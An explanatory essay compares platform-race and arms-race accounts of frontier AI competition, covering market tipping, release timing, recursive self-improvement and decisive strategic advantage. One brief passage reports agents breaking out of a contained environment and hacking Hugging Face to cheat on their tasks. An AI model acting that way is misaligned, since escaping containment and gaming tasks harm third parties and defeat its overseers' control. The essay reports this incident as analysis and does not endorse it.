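# Platform race or arms race: how competition among frontier AI developers is described, and what each description implies for speed

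## What is the difference between a platform race and an arms race?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), SpaceXAI (Grok) and Meta. China's include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, according to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. They sell much the same things: chatbot subscriptions, software agents that do office or programming work, and access for outside developers who build products on a model. These developers pay by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. For example, when Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 went on general sale in October 2026, a million tokens of input cost 10 or 50 cents, depending on the length of the request, according to International Business Times'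 *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

These models also help to build their successors. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that this has started across the industry and is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Models cannot yet run the whole process without people.

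The two descriptions of competition among frontier AI developers differ mainly in how much the loser keeps. In a platform race, companies compete to provide the system that customers and outside developers build on, and runners-up can still earn well, as Apple did with the Mac during the many years when Windows dominated. In an arms race, each side speeds up because falling behind would leave it at the other's mercy.

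| | Platform race | Arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | Customers, outside developers and the income they bring | Power over rivals, or safety from theirs |
| Value of second place | High: a smaller business, often a profitable one | Low: the loser depends on the winner's restraint |
| Finish line | None: customers can choose again when a better or cheaper model appears | None in an ordinary arms race; some people think AI has one, a point after which nobody can catch the leader |
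| What a month's lead buys | Sales and publicity until rivals match the product | Usually little; close to such a point, perhaps everything |
| Who bears the harm of haste | First the developer and its customers, through faulty products | Both sides, and bystanders |

Current valuations suggest that second place in AI is worth a great deal. OpenAI slipped behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion against OpenAI's $10 billion (the two have historically counted revenue differently). Yet OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), while Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion, which puts OpenAI at about nine-tenths of Anthropic's value. This ratio somewhat overstates the value of second place, because investors are also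 paying for the chance that OpenAI retakes the lead.

The distinction in the last row of the table is the least firm, because a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one developer's haste raises for everyone, can also arise in a purely commercial contest. Who gets hurt depends on what the technology can do, whichever kind of contest produced it. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Hugging Face was neither OpenAI's customer nor its enemy in this incident.

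### The platform description

Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, sorts AI competition into four kinds in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a paper for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. In a simple race, the first to reach a given benchmark score wins. In an arms race, the sides keep secrets and deny each other supplies. An innovation race runs over many rounds and has many winners. A platform race is an "infinite game" in which success depends on how widely people adopt each system. Graylin thinks Washington has invested heavily in the first two kinds while China increasingly competes in the other two.

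His evidence is mostly about how widely Chinese models are used and how little they cost. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 derivative models. The Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year performed within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. In 2025, the most popular model on Cursor, a programming tool that offers a choice of models, changed nearly every month.

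This is good evidence that a runner-up can do well, but weaker evidence that anyone is building a platform like Windows, since programmers who change models every month are not tied to any of them. The law professors Arbel and Tokson note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that AI products show few network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it. So the term describes what the companies are trying to win better than what they have won so far. Forbes India's *Inside the AI platform battle* compared the contest to an operating system war, with companies building their models into office software, search engines and developer tools to keep users.

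The White House has used a similar measure for the contest between countries. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* reported that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share". He meant the share of the world that uses American chips, models and applications, and he suggested measuring it by the number of tokens that models process, though these are hard to count, especially for Chinese systems. On this basis, he defended selling older American chips to China, arguing that the sales take revenue from Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, and so slow it down. Amodei objected that the same chips help to improve Chinese models, which eventually reduces America's market share. Both were arguing about customers, whereas someone who believed in an arms race would care far less about sales than about the rival's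 strength.

At another event that month, Krishnan described the race differently, saying that the administration saw "an insurmountable lead" for the United States if it built enough, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). Such a lead would be permanent, unlike market share, which a company or a country can lose and win back.

### The arms-race description

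Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the arms-race description at length in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. His central claim is that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, will give whoever leads in it a "decisive military advantage". Theorists use a broader term, decisive strategic advantage, for a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.

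Aschenbrenner expects that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and that they would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how much a technological lead matters in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition, with a lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years, destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks it would probably be enough even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors.

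If military research makes a century of progress in a decade, it moves at ten times the normal speed, so a lead of two or three years equals the coalition's 20 or 30 year lead in technology in the Gulf War. A lead of two months amounts to less than two years of normal progress, which would not have won that war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner does say that "mere months could be decisive", but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within those months.

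Even with the longer lead, the leading country has to turn its AI advantage into working weapons before the other side catches up. Graylin points out that the American military can take over 12 months to certify a single model for secure use. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even radically advanced AI could disarm China, since many of its nuclear systems are not on any network. Neither objection defeats the argument, because Aschenbrenner's scenario includes physical attack as well as hacking, and a government in fear for its survival might drop its certification rules. But both problems would add delays, and the argument allows little time for them.

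He wants the leader to have a long lead partly so that it can slow down, and he does not conclude that it should simply go as fast as possible. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead for safety, perhaps by stopping for six months at a critical moment, whereas a country two months ahead would have no margin to do so.

### Electricity, cars and stealth bombers

Scott Alexander argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that developing a technology first usually doesn't change the balance of power between countries. He was replying to people who opposed any delay to AI because China might win. Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, and he got rich, but the balance of power stayed the same and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota and Tesla now matter as much as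 their companies do. The pioneers of computing were British and American, but the centre of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan.

Alexander's exception is nuclear weapons, and his explanation of it carries the argument. A country either has a nuclear bomb or it doesn't; there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. Stealth bombers are the more usual case. When the United States developed them, its rivals were left with planes that were somewhat easier to see. He puts AI with the bombers, since a developer two years behind has a worse model, and a worse model is still useful. AI would resemble the bomb only in a fast takeoff, where a system crosses some threshold and then improves itself so quickly that a rival six months behind wakes up to find the contest over. (Aschenbrenner names stealth too, as an example of what superintelligence is not. The two men agree on the categories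 and disagree about where AI belongs.)

Alexander argues that someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology has no reason to fear coming second, and so no reason to skip safety work to win. Someone who expects a fast takeoff does have a reason to fear coming second, he says, but should fear the AI even more, because nobody would have time to find and correct its faults between one level of ability and the next. He thinks many people who talk about the race fear losing as if takeoff will be fast, but treat safety as if AI were an ordinary technology.

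The dilemma is a strong argument against that position, but a weaker one against the view that AI will improve itself over months or years, quickly enough for a lead to widen and slowly enough for its makers to keep control. Alexander considers only an overnight leap or business as usual, but a lead might become permanent without any leap. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, describe one such possibility, a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI brings wider use, wider use funds further investment, and the gap grows until followers cannot close it. In 2023 Alexander was also sceptical of fast takeoff because computing power so often limits progress. That limit may still hold, but self-improvement was a thought experiment then, and the companies now report it in their own work.

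Alexander's historical cases therefore don't settle whether a lead in AI can become impossible for rivals to close, however much they spend or hurry. The choice between the two descriptions largely depends on this. If rivals can always catch up, second place keeps its value and the contest resembles the one for cars. But if a lead can become permanent, even a small chance of being shut out for good may outweigh a great deal of ordinary profit.

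### Companies and states

Graylin, Krishnan and Aschenbrenner were all talking about the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, under the same government, and speakers often switch from one contest to the other. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, a reporter asked President Trump whether it should. Although the question was about companies, Trump answered that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

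A platform race and an arms race differ in what the loser suffers. A company that loses may go bankrupt, but its investors have other holdings and its engineers can work for the winner. The people of a defeated country have no similar way to escape the loss. The races also differ in who could stop them, since Congress can bind every American developer at once but no authority can bind both the United States and China. Amodei separates them for roughly this reason. His plan has one step for coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government support, and a separate, harder step for coordination with authoritarian governments.

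Conflating the two kinds of race is useful to AI companies. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who argued against separate state AI laws because “we’re in a race with China”, using a reason for national effort as a reason to regulate particular firms lightly. The AI Now Institute argues more broadly in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that merging economic and security goals as an arms race wins American AI firms government patronage and shelters them from regulation. Governments also conflate the two. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan promises military as well as economic benefits to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", which is a platform owner's measure of success. According to Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 takes "the AI arms race" as given and asks for systems whose parts the military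 can replace "at commercial velocity".

Still, a contest between companies need not be a platform race. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 describes a business that sells subscriptions and metered access, which suggests that the company is competing for customers. But Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), found that the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it.

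## Why does competing to be the platform reward speed?

A company can have good reasons to hurry even when losing would cost it only money. In some markets, a small early lead in customers grows until one or two firms hold almost the whole market, which economists call tipping. If AI is such a market, the months before it tips are worth far more than the months after. AI developers also have a more immediate reason to hurry, since they can charge a high price for a new model only until rivals match it.

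### How a market tips

The classic account is Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). A telephone is more useful when more people own one, which is a direct network effect. The effect is indirect for a personal computer, because programmers write more software for the kind that more people own. In both cases a sensible buyer has to guess how many other people will buy.

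In their model, a customer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is its value to that customer if nobody else has it, y is the number of users the customer expects it to have, and v(y) is the value those users add. Suppose two firms sell incompatible products that are equally good and cost nothing to make. The first firm's sales are (A + 2v₁ − v₂)/3 and the second's are (A + 2v₂ − v₁)/3, where A is the highest r of any customer, and v₁ and v₂ are the values of the networks that people expect the two firms to have. If everyone expects the second firm to have no users, v₂ is zero, and the firm sells nothing once v₁ is as large as A. It fails because of those expectations, since its product is just as good. Both firms could survive if people expected their networks to be equal.

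A firm therefore gains from looking like the winner while customers are still deciding, and releasing first can help it do so. Compatibility removes most of this advantage, because the users of both products then count as one network. In the model, compatible firms split the market equally. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while those with small networks tend to want it.

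Many platforms have to attract two groups at once. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, give the example of game consoles, where players want a console with many games and developers want one with many players. In their model, the volume of business is one side's demand multiplied by the other's, so a console with a million players and no games does no business. Console makers therefore treat players as a loss leader and earn their money from developers, through royalties on each game. Makers of PC operating systems did the reverse, supporting developers with tools and charging users.

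Once a firm is ahead, switching costs help keep it there. They lead firms to charge little while customers are choosing and more once leaving has become expensive, which *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), drawing on older economic theory, calls "invest then harvest". Economies of scale also help the leader. A model that costs $1 billion to train costs $10 per customer if 100 million people pay for it, and $100 if 10 million do. A firm with more users also collects more data about what they want, which it can use to improve the product and attract still more users.

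### Is AI that kind of market?

Network effects are probably the weakest of these forces in AI. A Windows program ran only on Windows, so its maker cared a great deal about how many people owned Windows. An application built on Claude can run in any browser, and its users don't need to know about Anthropic, so its maker gains little from Claude's other customers.

OpenAI may be trying to change this. Ben Thompson's technology newsletter, Stratechery, covered a feature called Sign In With ChatGPT alongside OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026. If other companies' products come to rely on ChatGPT accounts, outside developers will have a reason to care how many people have one.

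For now, software developers can change models fairly easily. Their software sends requests to a model through an API, or programming interface, and different companies' APIs are similar enough that a marketplace called OpenRouter can offer many models through one API. This similarity is close to what Katz and Shapiro meant by compatibility. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that multi-homing, or using several competing models at once, was common among applications on OpenRouter. New models there gained users rapidly, and their usage settled within weeks.

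Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) also used data from Microsoft's cloud in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, and found frequent turnover among the leading models and the companies that make them. The share of firms using several models grew over time, but most firms still did most of their work with one, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives more than relying on them. But an alternative can restrain prices even for firms that don't adopt it. According to industry reports described in *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek has anchored the price of Chinese models since early 2025, including for customers who never switched to it.

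The evidence on switching costs is less clear. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which customers can use only through services their makers control, handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which anyone can download and run and which performed about 90% as well. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) presents this as a sign of switching costs. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers were probably paying for something they thought was better or more dependable. The paper also mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek when the saving was large enough.

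Businesses that adapt a model to their own needs find it harder to switch to another. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a company that builds an application on one developer's model before a rival developer arrives. As people use the application, the company learns to adapt that model more cheaply, but some of this skill would be useless with another model. The first developer may then make its model less open to keep the company from switching, much as Katz and Shapiro's large firms resisted compatibility.

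Agents raise switching costs further. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that directs the model, gives it tools and checks its work. In Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* (2025), Thompson thought Anthropic was in a risky position because developers, and companies like Cursor, could easily replace its models. He saw Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a way to reduce that risk. In Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (March 2026), he argued that the best agents need a model and a harness that fit each other closely. His main evidence was Microsoft, which had wanted customers to be able to swap models freely but had just launched Copilot Cowork, an office agent that didn't let them.

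Whether users stay with one agent is less clear. Thompson wrote in July 2026 that people tend to stay with whichever coding agent they start with, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. But a few months earlier, the blogger benn, in *Leaderbored*, described skilled programmers leaving Claude Code for Codex within about a week of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.5. Both accounts are impressions rather than counts. Both could be true if most users stay while the most demanding ones switch to the best model, but those demanding users may also spend the most.

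Ordinary chatbot users have a different reason to stay. An assistant that has talked with someone for years has a record of that person's preferences, work and worries, and a new one would have to build that record from nothing. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that such memory will concentrate the market, but less so where people have a right to take their data with them and different assistants can read it. Memory is probably the strongest lock-in AI companies have, and because it builds up slowly, a company that attracts users a year earlier has an extra year of it to keep them from leaving.

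Scale favours large developers, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But their advantage is limited, unlike Microsoft's, because every answer from an AI model uses scarce computing power, whereas another copy of Windows cost almost nothing. Benn suggests that this handicaps the leader, because customers rush to the best model and its maker has to use more of its computers to serve them. That leaves fewer to train the next model, while a rival with fewer customers can put its computers into training. He admits that this is too simple, because companies can serve customers and train models at the same time, and can rent more computers. Still, it fits his account of how the lead passed from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic and back to OpenAI between 2023 and the spring of 2026.

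The theory predicts that user data will cause the most extreme tipping. According to *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the outcome depends on the ratio of how strongly usage improves a model to how quickly old data loses its benefit. Several firms can coexist when this ratio is low, but above a certain threshold the market tends towards a natural monopoly. The paper argues that newer training methods are pushing AI over the threshold, but so far the lead has changed hands often, which is evidence against this. A company that lacks data can also buy it. According to *The Warring States Period*, an essay for investors about AI companies, SpaceXAI acquired Cursor and used its data to train Grok 4.5, which made SpaceXAI a serious competitor again.

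AI developers nevertheless subsidize usage heavily. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Thompson cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 worth of Claude tokens or $14,000 worth of Codex tokens. Even if Anthropic spends only 30 cents to produce a dollar's worth of tokens, a subscriber who uses the whole allowance costs it $2,400. Thompson thinks the companies want the data as well as the customers.

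The market for models has therefore not tipped to a single developer, and it is unlikely to soon because customers can switch easily. The markets for agents and personal assistants are more likely to tip because the customer's habits and history become part of the product. This gives developers a stronger reason to release agents and assistants quickly than to rush the underlying models.

### The premium window

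A developer with no hope of becoming the next Microsoft would still want to release its models quickly. Dean Ball explained why in a June 2026 essay quoted in Willison (2026). Companies spend enormous sums to train a frontier model and earn back a significant part of the cost in the first few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay therefore uses up part of that short period.

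Ball was objecting to government limits on who could use new models. He had been the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and that same month he announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He therefore had a stake in the argument, but data on what customers buy support it. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to a later version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, so developers soon earn very little from last year's abilities. Customers have used some of the savings to move up to better models. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of that year, according to a passage from the study reproduced in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

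Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model will earn a premium of $2 billion a month for four months, or $8 billion in total, until a rival releases one just as good. If the developer releases its model a month late and the rival keeps to its schedule, the premium lasts three months and totals $6 billion. If the developer was relying on the premium to cover $5 billion of training costs, its surplus falls from $3 billion to $1 billion. This loss is painful but recoverable, because the developer can go on selling the model at ordinary prices and will have another chance to earn a premium with its next one. A four-month delay would lose the whole $8 billion, but a longer delay would not lose any more of the premium.

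The example assumes that the rival's release date is fixed, which is reasonable if the rival does its own research. But some rivals are fast followers, which keep up by reusing what the leader has discovered or released. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival that relies on distillation cannot start copying until the leader's model is out, so a month's delay by the leader delays the rival by a month too. The leader's window then opens later but still lasts four months. At an interest rate of 1% a month, receiving the $8 billion a month late costs about $80 million, a twenty-fifth of what the same delay costs against an independent rival. Most developers face both kinds of competitor, so the cost of a delay probably lies between these figures and depends mostly on how close the nearest independent rival is.

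### Where will the lasting profit be?

If the premium on each model lasts only a few months, it is unclear how anyone makes money in the long run. People who follow the industry disagree, and their answers imply different kinds of haste.

One possibility is that AI becomes a commodity, like oil or copper, which buyers choose on price because one supplier's product is as good as another's. Thompson came close to this view in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*, written in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model near the frontier. For many useful tasks, he argued, several models can already produce the same result, so what will matter is who can produce it most cheaply. He gives an example in which customers want 25 units of a commodity at a price of $20:

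| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold | Profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 |

Supplier B earns half as much as A, a good result for second place. C goes bankrupt because it has nothing left to pay for fixed costs such as research. In a commodity market, then, having the highest costs is much worse than coming second.

Thompson does not conclude that the leading American developers are in trouble, because they reach each level of ability months before their rivals and can spend those months making it cheaper to provide. Speed therefore helps developers even when the product is a commodity. He also thinks that models are not yet priced as commodities, because customers want more computing power than anyone can supply. Anthropic's profits support this view. Its gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to more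 than 70% in about six months, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported in Qiu's *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack*, and sellers of commodities rarely manage that except in a shortage.

*The Warring States Period* counts ten developers working at large scale (five American, four Chinese and one French) and expects the lead to keep moving among them unless one achieves a breakthrough in recursive self-improvement. The developer with the best model can still charge more for the hardest tasks, but not enough to support several companies worth trillions of dollars. Developers will therefore look for more ordinary ways to keep customers. For example, ChatGPT's memory keeps users from leaving, which lets OpenAI sell advertising to reach them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are working with private equity firms to get their systems into the companies those firms own. On this view, the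 important race is to become part of a customer's routine before a competitor does.

Benn thinks computing capacity is the only lasting advantage. Competitors soon match any model and researchers change jobs, but a worldwide network of data centres takes years to build. If that is right, a developer should hurry to secure chips and electricity, and a few weeks' difference in release dates matters little.

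Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang emphasized installed base, the number of machines already in use that can run a developer's software. In a podcast interview excerpted by Lockwood, he called it "the single most important part of an architecture", because programmers want their work to reach many people. He described how Nvidia put CUDA, its system for programming its chips, in graphics cards sold to ordinary consumers. CUDA added about 50% to the cost of each chip when the company's gross margin was only about 30%, and it used up all of Nvidia's gross profit. Nvidia accepted this so that every researcher and engineering student could have a machine that ran CUDA, years before it knew what they would do with it.

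This is Rochet and Tirole's loss leader on a very large scale, and it is the best precedent for the subsidised subscriptions that AI companies sell now. The parallel is imperfect because software written for CUDA takes a lot of work to run on other chips, whereas an application built on one AI model can often switch to another with small changes. Even CUDA doesn't fully lock developers in, since Anthropic has trained its models on Amazon's Trainium chips.

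### What a platform race predicts

If frontier developers are in a platform race, they should release new models as soon as they can sell them, and sooner when they think a rival is about to release one. They should sell below cost where customers are likely to stay, as with coding agents and assistants, and compete more closely on price where customers can leave at any time. Multi-homing, where customers use more than one platform, makes that competition harsher. In Rochet and Tirole's example, when most American Express customers also carry a Visa card, Visa can tempt shops to stop accepting American Express by cutting the fees it charges them.

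Customers who can leave also reward reliability. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 model, and Anthropic had to disable the model for everyone, though it later restored access. *The Warring States Period* argues that this confirmed customers' fears of losing access with little notice, and that more of them will now want AI they control. The essay also says that Claude Code damaged users' trust by secretly transmitting their time zones, which Anthropic intended as a defence against Chinese distillation. A developer that expects to sell to the same businesses for years has a commercial reason to avoid such episodes, and to delay a model that might delete a customer's files.

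This discipline covers only harms that customers notice and can trace to the product, and it weakens as customers become locked in. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* finds that when switching is expensive, a customer who discovers a problem can do less about it, so the seller has less reason to prevent it. Lock-in would make developers' profits secure and so let them slow down, but it would also make them less answerable for faults.

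A platform race should also leave room for companies that fall behind, as SpaceXAI shows. When earlier versions of Grok were no longer competitive, SpaceXAI had more computers than it needed and rented the extra ones to its rivals. According to *The Warring States Period*, Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month and Alphabet $920 million. SpaceXAI could use that money to train models that might catch up with theirs.

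## Could self-improving AI make a lead impossible to close?

A company in SpaceXAI's position can catch up by spending money only if the leaders improve slowly enough. Self-improving AI might make the leader improve too quickly for that, because the developer with the best AI would also have the best automated researchers building its next model.

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) described how machine self-improvement could work. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

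This argument leaves open how fast the explosion would be and how long it would last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later treated this as a question about returns on investment, asking whether an AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent would gain more with each round or less.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of that chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that if a project with a budget of $1 billion became 10,000 times as productive, its output would be $10 trillion a year, still only a modest fraction of the world's. Christiano agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it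 surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Developers have since become much larger. Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion a year if it grew 150-fold from its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

### What AI researchers made of AI can do

*What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes a hard version, in which a machine rewrites its own mind, from an easy version, in which AI takes over the work of human AI researchers. Companies are working on the easy version. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes AI doing a growing share of this work. A coding assistant might do 1% of what it takes to create a new AI, a more advanced system might do 50%, and an AI that could do anything humans do would do all of it.

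Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed account of how far this has gone. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic also considered somewhat high.

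Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. (Real training runs have less slack in them than this code, so they would not speed up by anything like 52 times.)

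Claude can also run a whole project once people have chosen the problem. Anthropic had a team of agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as the weak model alone, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, but their result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

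People are still better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the suggestion from one of the models, Mythos Preview, better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

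OpenAI described a similar division of labour that September in *Research acceleration* (2026). It reported that its research staff use 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Both companies sell coding agents and so have a reason to make them look good, but they also published these less flattering figures.

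### What still slows the loop

When only part of a job speeds up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole job can go. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does 90% of research work 50 times faster, while people do the remaining 10% at the old speed. The whole job then takes 0.9/50 + 0.1 = 0.118 of the original time, so it goes about 8.5 times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time at all, the job would go only 10 times faster. Anthropic has already encountered this limit. Human code review became a bottleneck there once Claude was writing so much of the code.

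Computing power is another limit, because researchers test ideas by training models, and the largest tests need many chips for a long time. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power. He expects the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Some sceptics also think that AI will lack data about the real world. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a nonprofit research organisation, replied in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that AI companies produce the most relevant data themselves, as records of how people do AI research. He called the shortage of computing power the strongest objection to a rapid takeoff driven by software.

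The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks these frictions will add up. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, written in March 2026, he accepts that models have become central to AI development but expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. One reason is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many changes work together. Another is that each extra agent helps less. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four, and some can use 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents running on similar models also tend to have the same ideas. Finally, executives will keep deciding who gets computing power, and they are unlikely to give an AI billions of dollars' worth to experiment with alone.

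Lambert's point about extra agents is weaker if AI can think of the tasks itself, as Anthropic's agents did within one project. AI has also advanced drastically faster since the summer, as Amodei described, which a linear trend would not predict. But Lambert's doubts about AI's judgement are still reasonable, since Anthropic found Claude weakest at judgement.

Anthropic describes three possible futures, which differ mainly in which of these limits holds:

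- Progress stalls, because good judgement can't come from scaling alone or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since none of the abilities it can measure has levelled off yet. A leader that stalled would give its followers time to catch up.
- AI does most of the work but people still choose the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks this is where the evidence points. A developer's lead would then depend partly on how quickly it found and fixed its own bottlenecks.
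- AI systems design their successors without people, and the pace depends on computing power and on how efficiently they use it.

The last of these is closest to Good's explosion, but it doesn't clearly favour the developer that reaches it first. If computing power determines the speed of improvement, a developer that starts later with twice as many chips might overtake the leader.

### What researchers expect

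For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had worked at one before, nine were academics, and the other five worked at other companies or nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

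The 25 participants in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) disagreed about whether automated AI research would lead to an explosion, with improvements feeding on each other. Of the 21 who gave a clear answer, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. But 16 of the 25 at some point doubted that an explosion would happen, so at least three must have expected automated researchers and still had those doubts. Participants at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Six participants worried about concentrated power, including the danger that whoever automated research first would pull permanently ahead.

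The sample is a poor guide to what the whole field thinks. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations. The split between company and academic researchers is also hard to interpret. Company researchers have watched their models exceed expectations, but people who believe in the technology are more likely to join those companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors.

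### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, four months apart. If capability doubles every d months, the leader is 2^(4/d) times as capable as the follower:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to follower's | Time for the follower to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 4 months |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 months |
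| 1 month | 16 times | 4 months |

Self-improvement alone therefore makes a lead more valuable without making it longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, at first overlooked this in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a reply to the view that rivals would always stay close behind the front-runner. He later withdrew a central part of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared the developers to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

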